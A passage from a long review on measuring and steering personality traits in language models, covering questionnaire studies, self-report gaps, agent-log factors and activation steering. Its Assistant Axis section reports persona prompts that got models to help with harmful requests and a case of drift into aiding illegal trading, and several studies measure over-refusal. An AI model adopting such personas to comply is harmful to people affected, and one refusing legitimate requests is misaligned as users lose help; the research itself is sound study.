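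The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b are even less reliable. In the detailed results for life events, every effect for Claude is, apart from rounding, the human effect multiplied by 1.3, 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the trait. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. According to the paper's text, Claude's neuroticism also rose by more than 14 points after divorce, but the detailed results show a slight fall.

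Even accurate figures would need careful interpretation, because the models were only imagining a divorce. The prompt told them to immerse themselves in the situation and reminded them of their earlier scores. A large shift in scores therefore mostly shows what a model has learned about how a recently divorced person would answer, and a model whose scores didn't shift would arguably be following the instruction badly.

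### English and Mandarin

Some of the reported differences between languages are tiny. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China tested five chatbots in English and Mandarin, and also tested Le Chat in French. According to Digital Trends, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.07 points higher for open-mindedness in Mandarin than in English, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.02 points lower. The BFI-2 has 12 items per trait, so raising one answer by one point adds 0.08 to the score, more than either difference. Thirty runs in each language might make such a gap statistically reliable, but a user would be unlikely to notice it.

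Gemini 2.0 Flash stood out more, with higher conscientiousness and less negative emotion in Mandarin. No chatbot fully matched the survey results for people in the corresponding country, so using a language doesn't give a chatbot the profile of a typical speaker. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design and how models interpreted the translated items. Using several independent translations would help identify differences that depend on one translator's choices, which are measurement error.

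Digital Trends reports that Anthropic examined Claude's open-ended behaviour in real conversations and found that it varied with the language and the version of Claude. Anthropic doesn't yet know whether this variation is a flaw or an appropriate adaptation to cultural norms. Speakers of different languages may also bring different problems to a chatbot, so a fair comparison has to match both the requests and the models.

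Language can also affect qualities that the Big Five don't measure. *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* (Çelebi, 2025) describes research by Jackson Lu and Lu Doris Zhang on OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE. The models' answers valued autonomy and formal logic in English and put more emphasis on social harmony in Chinese. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* (Dolan, 2026) notes that this could subtly influence users' decisions. A chatbot could have nearly identical trait scores in both languages and still give different advice about whether to take a job far from one's parents.

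### When the user changes and the reply doesn't

Few people would want an assistant so stable that it speaks to a panicking student exactly as it speaks to a confident one. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) call such an assistant "state-blind". They first tried to measure how much people vary, using 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users who had each written in three forums. Software extracted features from every post, and GPT-4o used these to fill in questionnaires as if it were the author. Differences within individuals accounted for 72 to 74 per cent of the variance in the scores, and differences between individuals accounted for the rest.

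These percentages include noise, which is large with only three posts per person. Even if people didn't differ at all, their three-post averages would differ by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. A calculation that ignores this would attribute (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 per cent, of the variance to lasting differences between people, almost as much as the study reports. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, correct for this and estimate that differences between people account for about 1 per cent of the variance.

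That is far below the 16 to 33 per cent that psychologists find when people rate their own behaviour through the day, so the scores are probably very noisy. The study used two methods to extract features from the posts, and the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average. The scores do contain some information, since posts in a depression forum scored higher on neuroticism and posts about personal finance scored higher on valuing security. Experience-sampling studies are still much better evidence of how much people vary.

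To test language models, Harry and colleagues wrote descriptions of six kinds of user, such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive". GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered 127 questions in their own words, with each description and with none. Adding any description changed the replies, but which description was added made little difference. The average similarity between a model's replies to the same question ranged from .77 to .85, where 1 means identical in meaning.

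This is suggestive evidence that open-ended behaviour is rigid, but it has some weaknesses. An index of meaning mostly reflects the topic, so it could miss a gentler tone. The difference between the user descriptions narrowly missed significance (p = .054), which is not good evidence that there was no difference. Also, 77 of the questions came from opinion surveys, where it may be right to give an anxious user and a confident user the same answer.

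Post-training may contribute to the problem. Developers often use reward models, programs that score replies, to decide which replies to reinforce. When Harry and colleagues gave three reward models identical replies with different descriptions of the user, one model raised its scores for replies to distressed users by 0.76 standard deviations and another lowered them by 1.12. A model trained on such inconsistent scores would be unlikely to learn when to adapt.

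### Personas that are too rigid and too fragile

Harry and Feng show both faults in simulated people. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users and rate its behaviour in different forums. When the prompt stated a fixed trait, differences between personas accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Naming the forum in the prompt lowered this only to 80 per cent. Both figures are far above the human share, whether that is taken as 1 or 33 per cent. For example, a persona described as sceptical stayed sceptical in almost every forum, even though real sceptics may be less so among friends.

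Harry and Feng's second experiment recreated a survey of 829 Black American adults about advertisements for a clinical trial. In the original survey, an advertisement about managing blood pressure drew less favourable responses, relative to one about contributing to science, both from people who trusted the healthcare system and from people who distrusted it than from neutral people. Harry and Feng summarised this pattern as six effects. Fixed personas reproduced the direction of five effects, but of none after the researchers added one neutral sentence naming the advertisement's theme.

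The effects that changed sign were probably small to begin with, because the fixed personas' ratings of an advertisement's appeal stayed close to 2 for distrust, 3 for neutrality and 4 for trust, whichever advertisement they saw. The original agreement with five of the six human effects was therefore weak evidence that the model had captured how these people respond.

Harry and Feng argue that more detailed personas can't solve the problem. A fixed persona's reply depends only on the persona, the situation and chance, so it can't reproduce reactions specific to an individual unless the persona contains information about them. This follows almost directly from their assumptions. They accept that a persona built from someone's behaviour in several situations could avoid this limitation, since it would amount to a written if-then profile.

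As an alternative, the researchers had software choose which side of a person each situation would bring out, such as a "medical skeptic", and told the model to act as that side. In the Reddit experiment, the share of variance between personas fell to 29 per cent, but the simulated users' individual reactions still bore almost no relation to those of the real users. In the advertising experiment, telling the model to act as the sceptical side lowered ratings by between 1.2 and 2.4 points on a five-point scale. The model readily changed its ratings when the prompt specified the relevant side, so the harder problem was choosing the right side for each person and situation.

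## Dimensions derived from what models themselves do

Psychologists found the five factors by collecting descriptions of how people differ and grouping them with factor analysis. Researchers can apply the same method to language models, starting with behaviours on which models differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. This approach doesn't assume the five human factors, which models' answers mostly fail to reproduce, and any dimensions it finds should at least suit chatbots.

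### What the researcher has to choose

The method needs a list of behaviours. English has thousands of words for how people differ but no comparable vocabulary for chatbots, so researchers have to build the list from something else, such as chatbots' known faults or whatever software can count in their output. Factor analysis can't find a dimension that no behaviour on the list reflects. Researchers can also create a dimension by accident, because ten slightly different measures of response length will correlate and form a factor.

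The choice of models matters because factors describe differences between models. If every model in the sample refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, that refusal can't contribute to a factor, however important it is. The choice of situations matters too, since a study that uses only programming tasks may miss differences in how models treat someone who is grieving.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common method is parallel analysis, in which the researcher runs the same analysis on random numbers and keeps only the factors that account for more variance than their counterparts in the random data. This sometimes leaves more factors than anyone can interpret, and then the researcher has to use judgement.

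### Three hundred items about chatbots

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, began with 12 tendencies that AI researchers had already seen vary between models, including over-refusal, hedging and agreeing with whatever the user thinks. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five short scenarios with four possible replies each, for a total of 300 items. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation.

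Contreras ran the factor analysis on the 240 statements. He had planned to use parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, but it gave 19, most of them small. So he compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution because it was the easiest to interpret and the most replicable. He then kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on a single factor.

| Factor | Statements | High scorers describe themselves as | An answer that raises the score |
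| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapting to the user and engaging | disagreeing that it treats each interaction as a single question and answer |
| Deference | 26 | staying within the request and withholding judgement | disagreeing that it suggests better methods unasked |
| Guardedness | 16 | cautious and quick to refuse | agreeing that it would rather refuse too much than too little |
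| Boldness | 10 | original, confident and opinionated | agreeing that it takes creative risks |
| Verbosity | 19 | adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | agreeing that it gives more background than the user asked for |

To test whether the factors replicate, Contreras analysed the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately and compared the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

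Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of statement i on the same factor in the two analyses. A value of 1 means the loadings have the same pattern, and researchers usually treat two factors as the same if the value is .95 or more. All five factors had values of at least .957.

Both halves contain the same 25 models, so this replication shows that the models repeat their answers, but not that another 25 models would produce the same factors. Contreras ran a better test by repeating the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time. At least 90 of the 100 statements always stayed with their original factor. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to .61, so that factor depends heavily on them.

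The confirmatory fit was poor. Contreras had set .90 as the minimum on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The factors reached only .53 when each statement could load on one factor, and .65 when statements could load on several. The index tends to fall as the number of items grows, but even a shortened version with 30 statements reached only .81.

### The agreement problem again

The five scales have alphas from .930 to .974, which would be excellent in a human questionnaire. But in the published scoring key, disagreeing raises the score on all 29 responsiveness statements and all 26 deference statements, while agreeing raises it on all 16 guardedness statements and all 10 boldness statements. Contreras had balanced the original statements between the two directions, but the balance disappeared when the factor analysis regrouped them. These four scales therefore can't separate a trait from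 a habit of choosing high or low numbers, so their high alphas are weak evidence of a trait.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, scored 1.49 on responsiveness. Every statement on that scale is reverse-scored, so its average answer was 6 − 1.49, or 4.51, and it agreed with most of the 29 statements. Those statements include both that it reinterprets requests it finds unhelpful and that it does things the user's way without comment.

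Some correlations between the scales also fit this explanation. A model that favours high numbers should score low on responsiveness and high on boldness, and across the 25 models the two scales correlate at −.63. Deference and guardedness, which are also scored in opposite directions, correlate at −.64. But a preference for high numbers can't be the whole explanation, because it would also make boldness and guardedness rise together, and they were only weakly related. Contreras accepts that a tendency to agree may have inflated the alphas.

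The models' scores also depended on the question format. The scores Contreras calculated from the scenarios had an average correlation of −.07 with the scores for the same tendencies from the statements.

### Comparing the answers with 2,500 replies

Contreras then tested whether the self-descriptions match behaviour. He wrote 20 everyday requests, four aimed at each factor. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, gives a bold model the chance to be opinionated. Each model answered every request five times, producing 2,500 replies in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, using one statement for each factor. For guardedness, the statement was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked", or its opposite. Three models also rated all the replies except those from their own developers' models.

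| Correlation across 25 models | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so the replies contained differences that accurate self-descriptions could have matched, but the models' self-descriptions mostly didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

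Noisy human ratings can't explain most of this. The highest correlation that two imperfect measures can be expected to reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, and the human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, so the limit was about .78. The observed correlation was −.14. (An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.)

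Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of its limit of .56, but with only 25 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.18 to .70. Self-rated verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, so models that rate themselves as verbose may add more of what readers see as unrequested material without writing longer replies.

According to trait activation theory, a trait shows mainly in situations that call for it, and most of the 20 requests gave a model little reason to be guarded. On the four requests aimed at guardedness, the correlation between self-reported guardedness and human ratings rose to .35, which is encouraging for self-reports. But on the four requests aimed at responsiveness, the correlation fell to −.42. Both correlations rest on only six to nine ratings per model, so neither is dependable.

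The responsiveness results also suggest that checking a questionnaire against model judges alone may be misleading. Self-report correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, and controlling for the length and formatting of the replies didn't remove the difference. Perhaps models share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like and apply it both to themselves and to others. The difference was barely significant (p = .04) and was one of several that Contreras could have tested.

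### Whether borrowed words caused the gap

Contreras's statements described chatbots' own habits in words that suited chatbots, and four of the five scales still failed to predict behaviour. This counts against the simplest version of the objection that Big Five questionnaires fail on models only because their vocabulary comes from descriptions of people.

The new vocabulary didn't fix the one-directional scoring, however, and some rating statements are only loosely related to the scales they count toward. For example, a model's deference score rises when it disagrees with the statement that it matches the length of its replies to the complexity of the question, which has little to do with deference. So borrowed vocabulary can't be the only cause of the gap, but a better-balanced questionnaire about chatbots might do better than this one.

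The factors also come from what models said about their behaviour, so they are dimensions of self-description. Researchers have to factor-analyse records of behaviour to find the dimensions of what models actually do.

### Four kinds of evidence about personality

Funder's textbook sorts evidence about personality into four kinds, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies them to models.

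| Kind of data | For a person | For a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | a completed BFI | the same |
| Informant | a spouse's rating | ratings by people or judge models |
| Behavioural | an exam paper showing altered answers | a log of the steps it took |
| Life-outcome | school grades or a criminal record | perhaps its record of finished and failed jobs |

Self-reports are easy to collect, but respondents can be wrong about themselves. Informants see only some situations and have their own biases. Contreras's model judges, for example, rated verbosity almost entirely by length: their ratings had a correlation of .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Life outcomes matter to everyone but have many causes besides personality. Behavioural data don't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual, but psychologists rarely have much of it, because following people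 around is expensive and may change how they act. Language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, leave complete logs of what they do.

### Six dimensions from agents' logs

Zhao and colleagues gathered 345,667 of these logs from 21 public collections. They removed unsuitable logs and kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, kind of task and harness (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions). That left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, on 12 kinds of task, including programming, web browsing and customer service.

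They measured 318 features of each run. For 211 of them, they had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label every step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on. They then counted how often each kind of step occurred, which kinds occurred together or followed one another, and when in the run they occurred. The other 107 came from a program that counts types of word, such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

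A model that appears mostly in programming logs will look different from one that appears mostly in customer service, so the researchers estimated the effects of task and harness and subtracted them. They then kept only features that passed three tests:

- **Stability:** a model's average on a task had to be similar in two random halves of its runs, with a reliability of at least .70. This left 179 features.
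- **Consistency:** models had to keep roughly the same rank order from one task to another, with an average correlation of at least .30. This left 118.
- **Discrimination:** differences between models had to account for at least 10 per cent of the remaining variance between runs. This left 79.

Sixty-one features passed the stability test but failed the consistency test. Models differed reliably on them within a task but changed rank between tasks. If-then profiles would produce this pattern, but a search for broad traits discards such features.

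The researchers analysed the action and word features separately and used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, keeping two for actions and four for words.

| Factor | What a high scorer does | High | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planful | states its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
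| Talkative | writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7 |
| Energetic | narrates its checks with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | uses many words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | most models are near average |

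Some of these names are as misleading as "agreeableness". "Responsible" reflects polite, collaborative wording more than responsibility, and "talkative" doesn't measure how much a model writes.

### How far to trust the six

Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. They found the same two action factors in every repetition, with congruence of at least .97. The word factors were less stable. The analysis found four of them in only six repetitions, and between three and six in the others.

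The planful factor is partly a result of the chosen features, which include the share of steps that involve planning, the chance that planning follows reasoning, and the amount of planning early, midway and late in a run. A model that plans a lot will score high on all of these, so they were bound to correlate.

The labels are also doubtful. One person labelled 56 steps for comparison, and agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, corrected for chance, was only .30 overall and .22 for planning, where 1 would be perfect. Random mistakes would largely cancel over hundreds of thousands of steps, but a systematic mistake, such as missing plans that a model phrases tersely, would look like a trait. If some logs leave out a model's private reasoning, the model would also seem to plan less than it does.

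Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the published scores, once under a general name and once under a dated one. Both names probably refer to the same weights, so the two sets of scores should nearly match, which provides an unplanned test of reliability. They differ by a tolerable 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors, but on the absolutist factor one score is 2.38 and the other is −0.66, a gap of about three standard deviations. That factor may therefore reflect particular tasks or harnesses more than the model.

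### Predicting and identifying models

A feature that only just passes the discrimination test has 90 per cent of its variance between runs of the same model, so its value in a single run is weak evidence of which model produced that run. But its average over 30 runs would have a reliability of .77, by the Spearman-Brown formula. The strongest feature, how often a model writes "we", had 49 per cent of its variance between models.

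The dimensions modestly predict other outcomes. More planful models completed more tasks (r = .38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps. But newer models also tend to be more planful (r = .42) and may complete more tasks for other reasons, so the correlation can't establish that planfulness itself helps.

Big Five self-reports were almost unrelated to the six factors, with an average absolute correlation of .11. Extraversion correlated .07 with the energetic factor, and agreeableness correlated −.20 with the responsible factor, the opposite of what its wording suggests. These results agree with the earlier failures of self-report, although whether a model says "please" while fixing a program is a narrow test of agreeableness.

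Questionnaire answers can still identify models very well. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven human questionnaires, with 157 items on personality, moral views and related subjects. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese. If a model refused an item or gave an unusable answer, the software repeated the item up to four times before recording a non-answer.

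Non-answers made up 13 per cent of the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38 per cent of items unanswered, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 2 per cent. Models often declined items about extraversion or emotional stability but nearly always answered items about dominance or cruelty. These gaps may show which questions a model treats as inapplicable to itself, though most studies would count them as missing data.

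Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four of the five repetitions and had them identify the models in the fifth. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. The classifiers were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time from the answers, and 67 to 78 per cent from the non-answers alone. The best classifier trained in English and tested in Chinese was right 78 per cent of the time, and the best trained in Chinese and tested in English was right 73 per cent of the time.

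This shows that models have recognisable habits of answering, but not that they have traits. A classifier can identify a model from a quirk on a single item, such as always choosing 2 for a question about parties. The test also used the same items as the training, so it doesn't show that the habits extend to new ones. Despite the paper's title, all the "behaviour" consists of questionnaire answers, and Shao and colleagues say that researchers still need to check whether the profiles predict conduct elsewhere.

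### What new dimensions cost

Twenty-five models are very few for a factor analysis. Contreras's 240 statements form 28,680 pairs, and with so few models, about 1,400 of those pairs would correlate at .40 or stronger, positively or negatively, by chance even if none of the statements were related. Zhao and colleagues had more models, but the ones with published scores come from only 11 developers, and 18 of those models are OpenAI's, so they are far from independent.

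The dimensions may also go out of date quickly. The responsible factor correlates −.68 with release date, because newer models rarely write "we" or "please" while they work. If that continues, the factor will mainly separate old models from new ones. The five human factors have lasted for decades partly because people change much more slowly than software.

The new schemes are also hard to compare. Contreras's verbosity dimension concerns unrequested caveats and offers, and the talkative factor concerns full sentences, so a model could easily score high on one and low on the other. If every research group derives its own dimensions, nobody will be able to combine their results.

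The best reason to keep the Big Five as a shared vocabulary is that they allow models to be compared with people. Shao and colleagues gave models a standard 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their scores with those of 603,322 people who had answered the same items. The models were close to people on extraversion, but generally scored higher on the other four dimensions (counting emotional stability in place of neuroticism) and varied less. A questionnaire about over-refusal could not provide that comparison. The Big Five also give developers and users familiar words for the character they want a chatbot to play, and persona prompts can change how a model writes along all five dimensions.

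Measurements that use the same words aren't necessarily equivalent. The five factors are therefore reasonable for describing a character that a model plays or the impression its writing makes on readers, but measuring refusals is a better way to predict whether a model will refuse a nurse's question about doses.

### A usable description of one trait

A hospital would learn very little from a single score for guardedness. Any testable trait claim needs to specify the model version, the situations and the comparison group. A usable description should also include the behaviour the researcher measured, the model's average and spread, and how its behaviour changes with the situation. The following example describes an imaginary model, using invented numbers.

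| Part of the description | Example for guardedness (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | How much of the requested help a reply withholds when the request is legitimate, rated by two people from 0 (none) to 10 (all) |
| Situations sampled | 40 requests, ten each about medicine, law, computer security and household chemicals, in three wordings, with ten runs of each wording |
| Average | 3.5 |
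| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.6 between repeated runs, 0.4 between wordings and 2.1 between the four subjects |
| If-then profile | Medicine 2, law 2, computer security 7, household chemicals 3 |
| Version | Model K 2.1, default system prompt, temperature 1, tested in September 2026 |
| Comparison group | 30 current assistants from 12 developers, given the same requests; average 3.0, standard deviation between models 1.0 |

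Model K's average is half a standard deviation above the group's, so it would be rated slightly more guarded than most on a single trait score. If the other assistants averaged 4 on medicine and 3 on computer security, Model K would be less guarded than they are with a nurse who asks about doses, but much more guarded with an engineer who is testing a company's defences. Scores vary little between wordings, so this contrast probably doesn't come from how the researcher phrased the requests. The hospital and the security company would both learn more from the profile than from the average, and both would need a new test when version 2.2 came out.

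## What inside a model produces a trait and how traits can be changed

A hospital can use Model K's profile to predict how guarded the model will be, but the profile could explain that behavior only on the causal reading of traits, in which "guarded" refers to something inside the model that causes the behavior. Psychologists can rarely test this reading directly, because they can't adjust a person's extraversion and nothing else. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can read every number the network computes, change some of them and see how the replies change.

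### What would count as a cause

Suppose a model hedges its medical advice, refuses to explain how locks work and won't say which of two essays is better. If guardedness causes all three habits, a researcher should be able to reduce them all by lowering one internal variable. If each habit has its own cause, "guarded" is just a convenient summary, and the researcher will have to make three separate changes.

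The change should also leave unrelated behaviour alone. If an intervention stops a model from refusing requests by making it produce gibberish, that doesn't show that the researcher has found the source of its guardedness. The variable must also affect behaviour when nobody is intervening on it. Alcohol makes many people talkative, but it doesn't explain why some people talk more than others when sober. So the researcher needs to check that the variable rises and falls in ordinary conversations, and that its level predicts what the model does.

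Even then, the researcher would have explained only changes within one model. To explain why one model is more guarded than another, they would have to show that the variable differs between the two. Most experiments so far have intervened on one model at a time.

### Extracting a trait direction

As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers usually look for a trait by comparing the activations from replies that show it with those from replies that don't.

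To find a direction for sycophancy, for example, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under two opposite instructions, to flatter the user and to be candid. Another model scores how sycophantic each answer is, and the researcher discards answers that didn't follow the instruction. The researcher then averages the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtracts:

v = average with the trait − average without it

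Whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as their topics, mostly cancels. The result v is the trait direction. To test it, the researcher adds some multiple of it to the activations h while the model writes a new reply, which is called steering:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (6, 3) in flattering answers and (2, 3) in candid ones. The trait direction is the difference, (4, 0). If the activations in an ordinary reply are (3, 5), steering by adding half of this direction changes them to (5, 5). This moves the first number towards its average in flattering answers and leaves the second unchanged. A researcher can also measure how far activations lie along the direction without changing them. In this example, the measurement is 3 before steering and 5 after it.

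Runjin Chen and colleagues developed this procedure for character traits in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. They focused on three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Adding a trait's direction made the models show more of that trait. Subtracting it made them show less, but also lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular set of examples, worked better. Because the direction was already supplied, the training changed the weights less in that direction. When the researchers stopped adding it, the model showed less of the trait and had lost less of its general ability.

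This is good evidence that the directions can produce the traits, but weaker evidence about what the directions represent, because a direction includes anything that consistently differs between the two sets of answers. For example, if flattering answers also contain more exclamation marks, v will partly represent exclamation marks.

### From the Assistant to the trickster

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for about 240 traits in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They then applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the dimension along which the directions vary most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama.

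These numbers don't support the Five Factor Model, even though they are close to five. The 70 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and this analysis compares traits within one model, whereas psychologists analyse differences between people. The dimensions don't match the five factors either. The largest runs from traits such as "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to traits such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". It combines conscientiousness with low neuroticism and, especially in Llama, with agreeableness. Zierahn and colleagues found a similar mixture in questionnaire scores from 244 models, where four of the five traits nearly merged.

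Lu and colleagues think the dimension reflects how closely a model is behaving like the default Assistant. They had already run the same analysis on 275 roles, and the largest dimension there ran from roles such as "evaluator" and "consultant" to ones such as "trickster" and "ghost". The default Assistant was almost at one end of this dimension but nearer the middle of the others. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations when answering as itself, minus its average activations when playing the roles.

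Steering along this axis changed several kinds of behaviour. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style. Without steering, prompts that assigned the models a character who would help with harmful requests succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply.

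The axis nearly meets the test for a cause, because one variable affects what a model claims to be, how it writes and what it agrees to do. But it isn't a trait like agreeableness, because it measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, not what the new character is like. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, and Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon.

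Post-training probably didn't create the axis. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along it, the models more often completed the phrase "I would describe myself as" with words such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also used fewer extraverted and neurotic descriptions, while Llama used fewer that suggested openness. The base models had apparently learned to represent a helpful sort of person before post-training made that the default.

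### What moves a model along the axis

The axis also helps explain why some long conversations change how a model behaves. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

The evidence fits a reaction to the user better than a gradual wearing away of the Assistant character. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A particular kind of message therefore tends to put the model at a particular point, wherever it was before. This resembles an if-then profile, although earlier turns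 still matter because they influence what the user writes next. In one conversation, Qwen was playing an information broker who helped with illegal trading. A series of practical questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

A model's position on the axis also partly predicts its behavior. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an innocuous question in one of 275 roles, then asked it for something harmful. Qwen complied more often when its first answer was further from the Assistant on the axis, with correlations of .39 to .52 in magnitude. Steering experiments alone can't provide this evidence because they put a model in states it might never reach by itself. However, the range of roles was much wider than most users would ask for.

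To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum position τ on the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to have a length of 1, and p is the position of the current activations along it, then

h′ = h + (τ − p)v when p is below τ, and h′ = h otherwise.

If the minimum is 5, the software adds 3 units of v when the activations are at 2 and nothing when they are at 6. This makes the method gentler than constant steering. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones. They didn't test any frontier or reasoning models.

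### Features that work across situations

A direction for "calm" or "evil" is fairly specific. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for internal causes of the broader Big Five traits in an 8-billion-weight model from DeepSeek. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of averaging whole sets of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

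The researchers first wrote pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of someone high in a trait and the other of someone low in it. A pair for agreeableness might show sympathy and scorn toward a colleague who misses a deadline. Matching the situations matters because otherwise a feature for parties could be mistaken for a feature for extraversion. With 500 pairs for each trait, they looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. They then strengthened and weakened each candidate while the model answered open questions, and kept those that changed the replies in the expected way.

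The chosen features responded to more than particular words. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones, and in 349 and 20 after the researchers reworded everything. The neuroticism feature was less robust. The difference between its two counts fell from 274 to 151 after the rewording.

The main test used TRAIT's multiple-choice situations, which are separate from those used to find the features. The table gives the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait. For comparison, the last two columns show the results of using a persona prompt to raise or lower the trait.

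| Trait | No change | Feature raised | Feature lowered | Prompt for high | Prompt for low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 52 | 54 | 52 | 62 | 40 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 | 83 | 86 | 82 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 | 40 | 57 | 21 |
| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 | 63 | 76 | 61 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 | 10 | 22 | 13 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each of the five features can both raise and lower its trait. The evidence is convincing for neuroticism and extraversion, but the openness feature made almost no difference. The prompt changed openness and extraversion more than the features did, so the model could evidently express more or less of these traits than one feature could produce.

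When the researchers changed a feature, at least 94 per cent of answers remained valid. Ordinary steering with an averaged direction did much worse. For neuroticism, it raised the share of high-trait choices to 93 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the answers were valid. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers steered at whichever layer contained their chosen feature, which may not be the best layer for an averaged direction. Still, the result shows why a trait score alone can be misleading when an intervention damages the replies.

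Changing the same features also affected performance on SocialEval, a test of social skills. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill and perspective-taking but made the model worse at managing details. The researchers regard such trade-offs as consistent with findings about people. Some are, but raising neuroticism also improved the model's social warmth, which few psychologists would have predicted. Because the test covers many skills and the literature on people is large, it is fairly easy to find a precedent for a result afterwards.

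This is probably the most direct evidence that a single internal variable can shift a broad trait across many situations. Still, TRAIT scores are averages, so they could rise even if a feature had a strong effect in some situations and none in others. The main results also cover only each feature's effect on its own trait, and it would be a mistake to call something an extraversion feature if it raised agreeableness just as much.

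### Knowing how traits go together

A model might contain a detailed account of human personality traits without having those traits itself. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested how closely one model's account matches people's. For the human data, 3.4 million volunteers took an online quiz in which they rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits count as related if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

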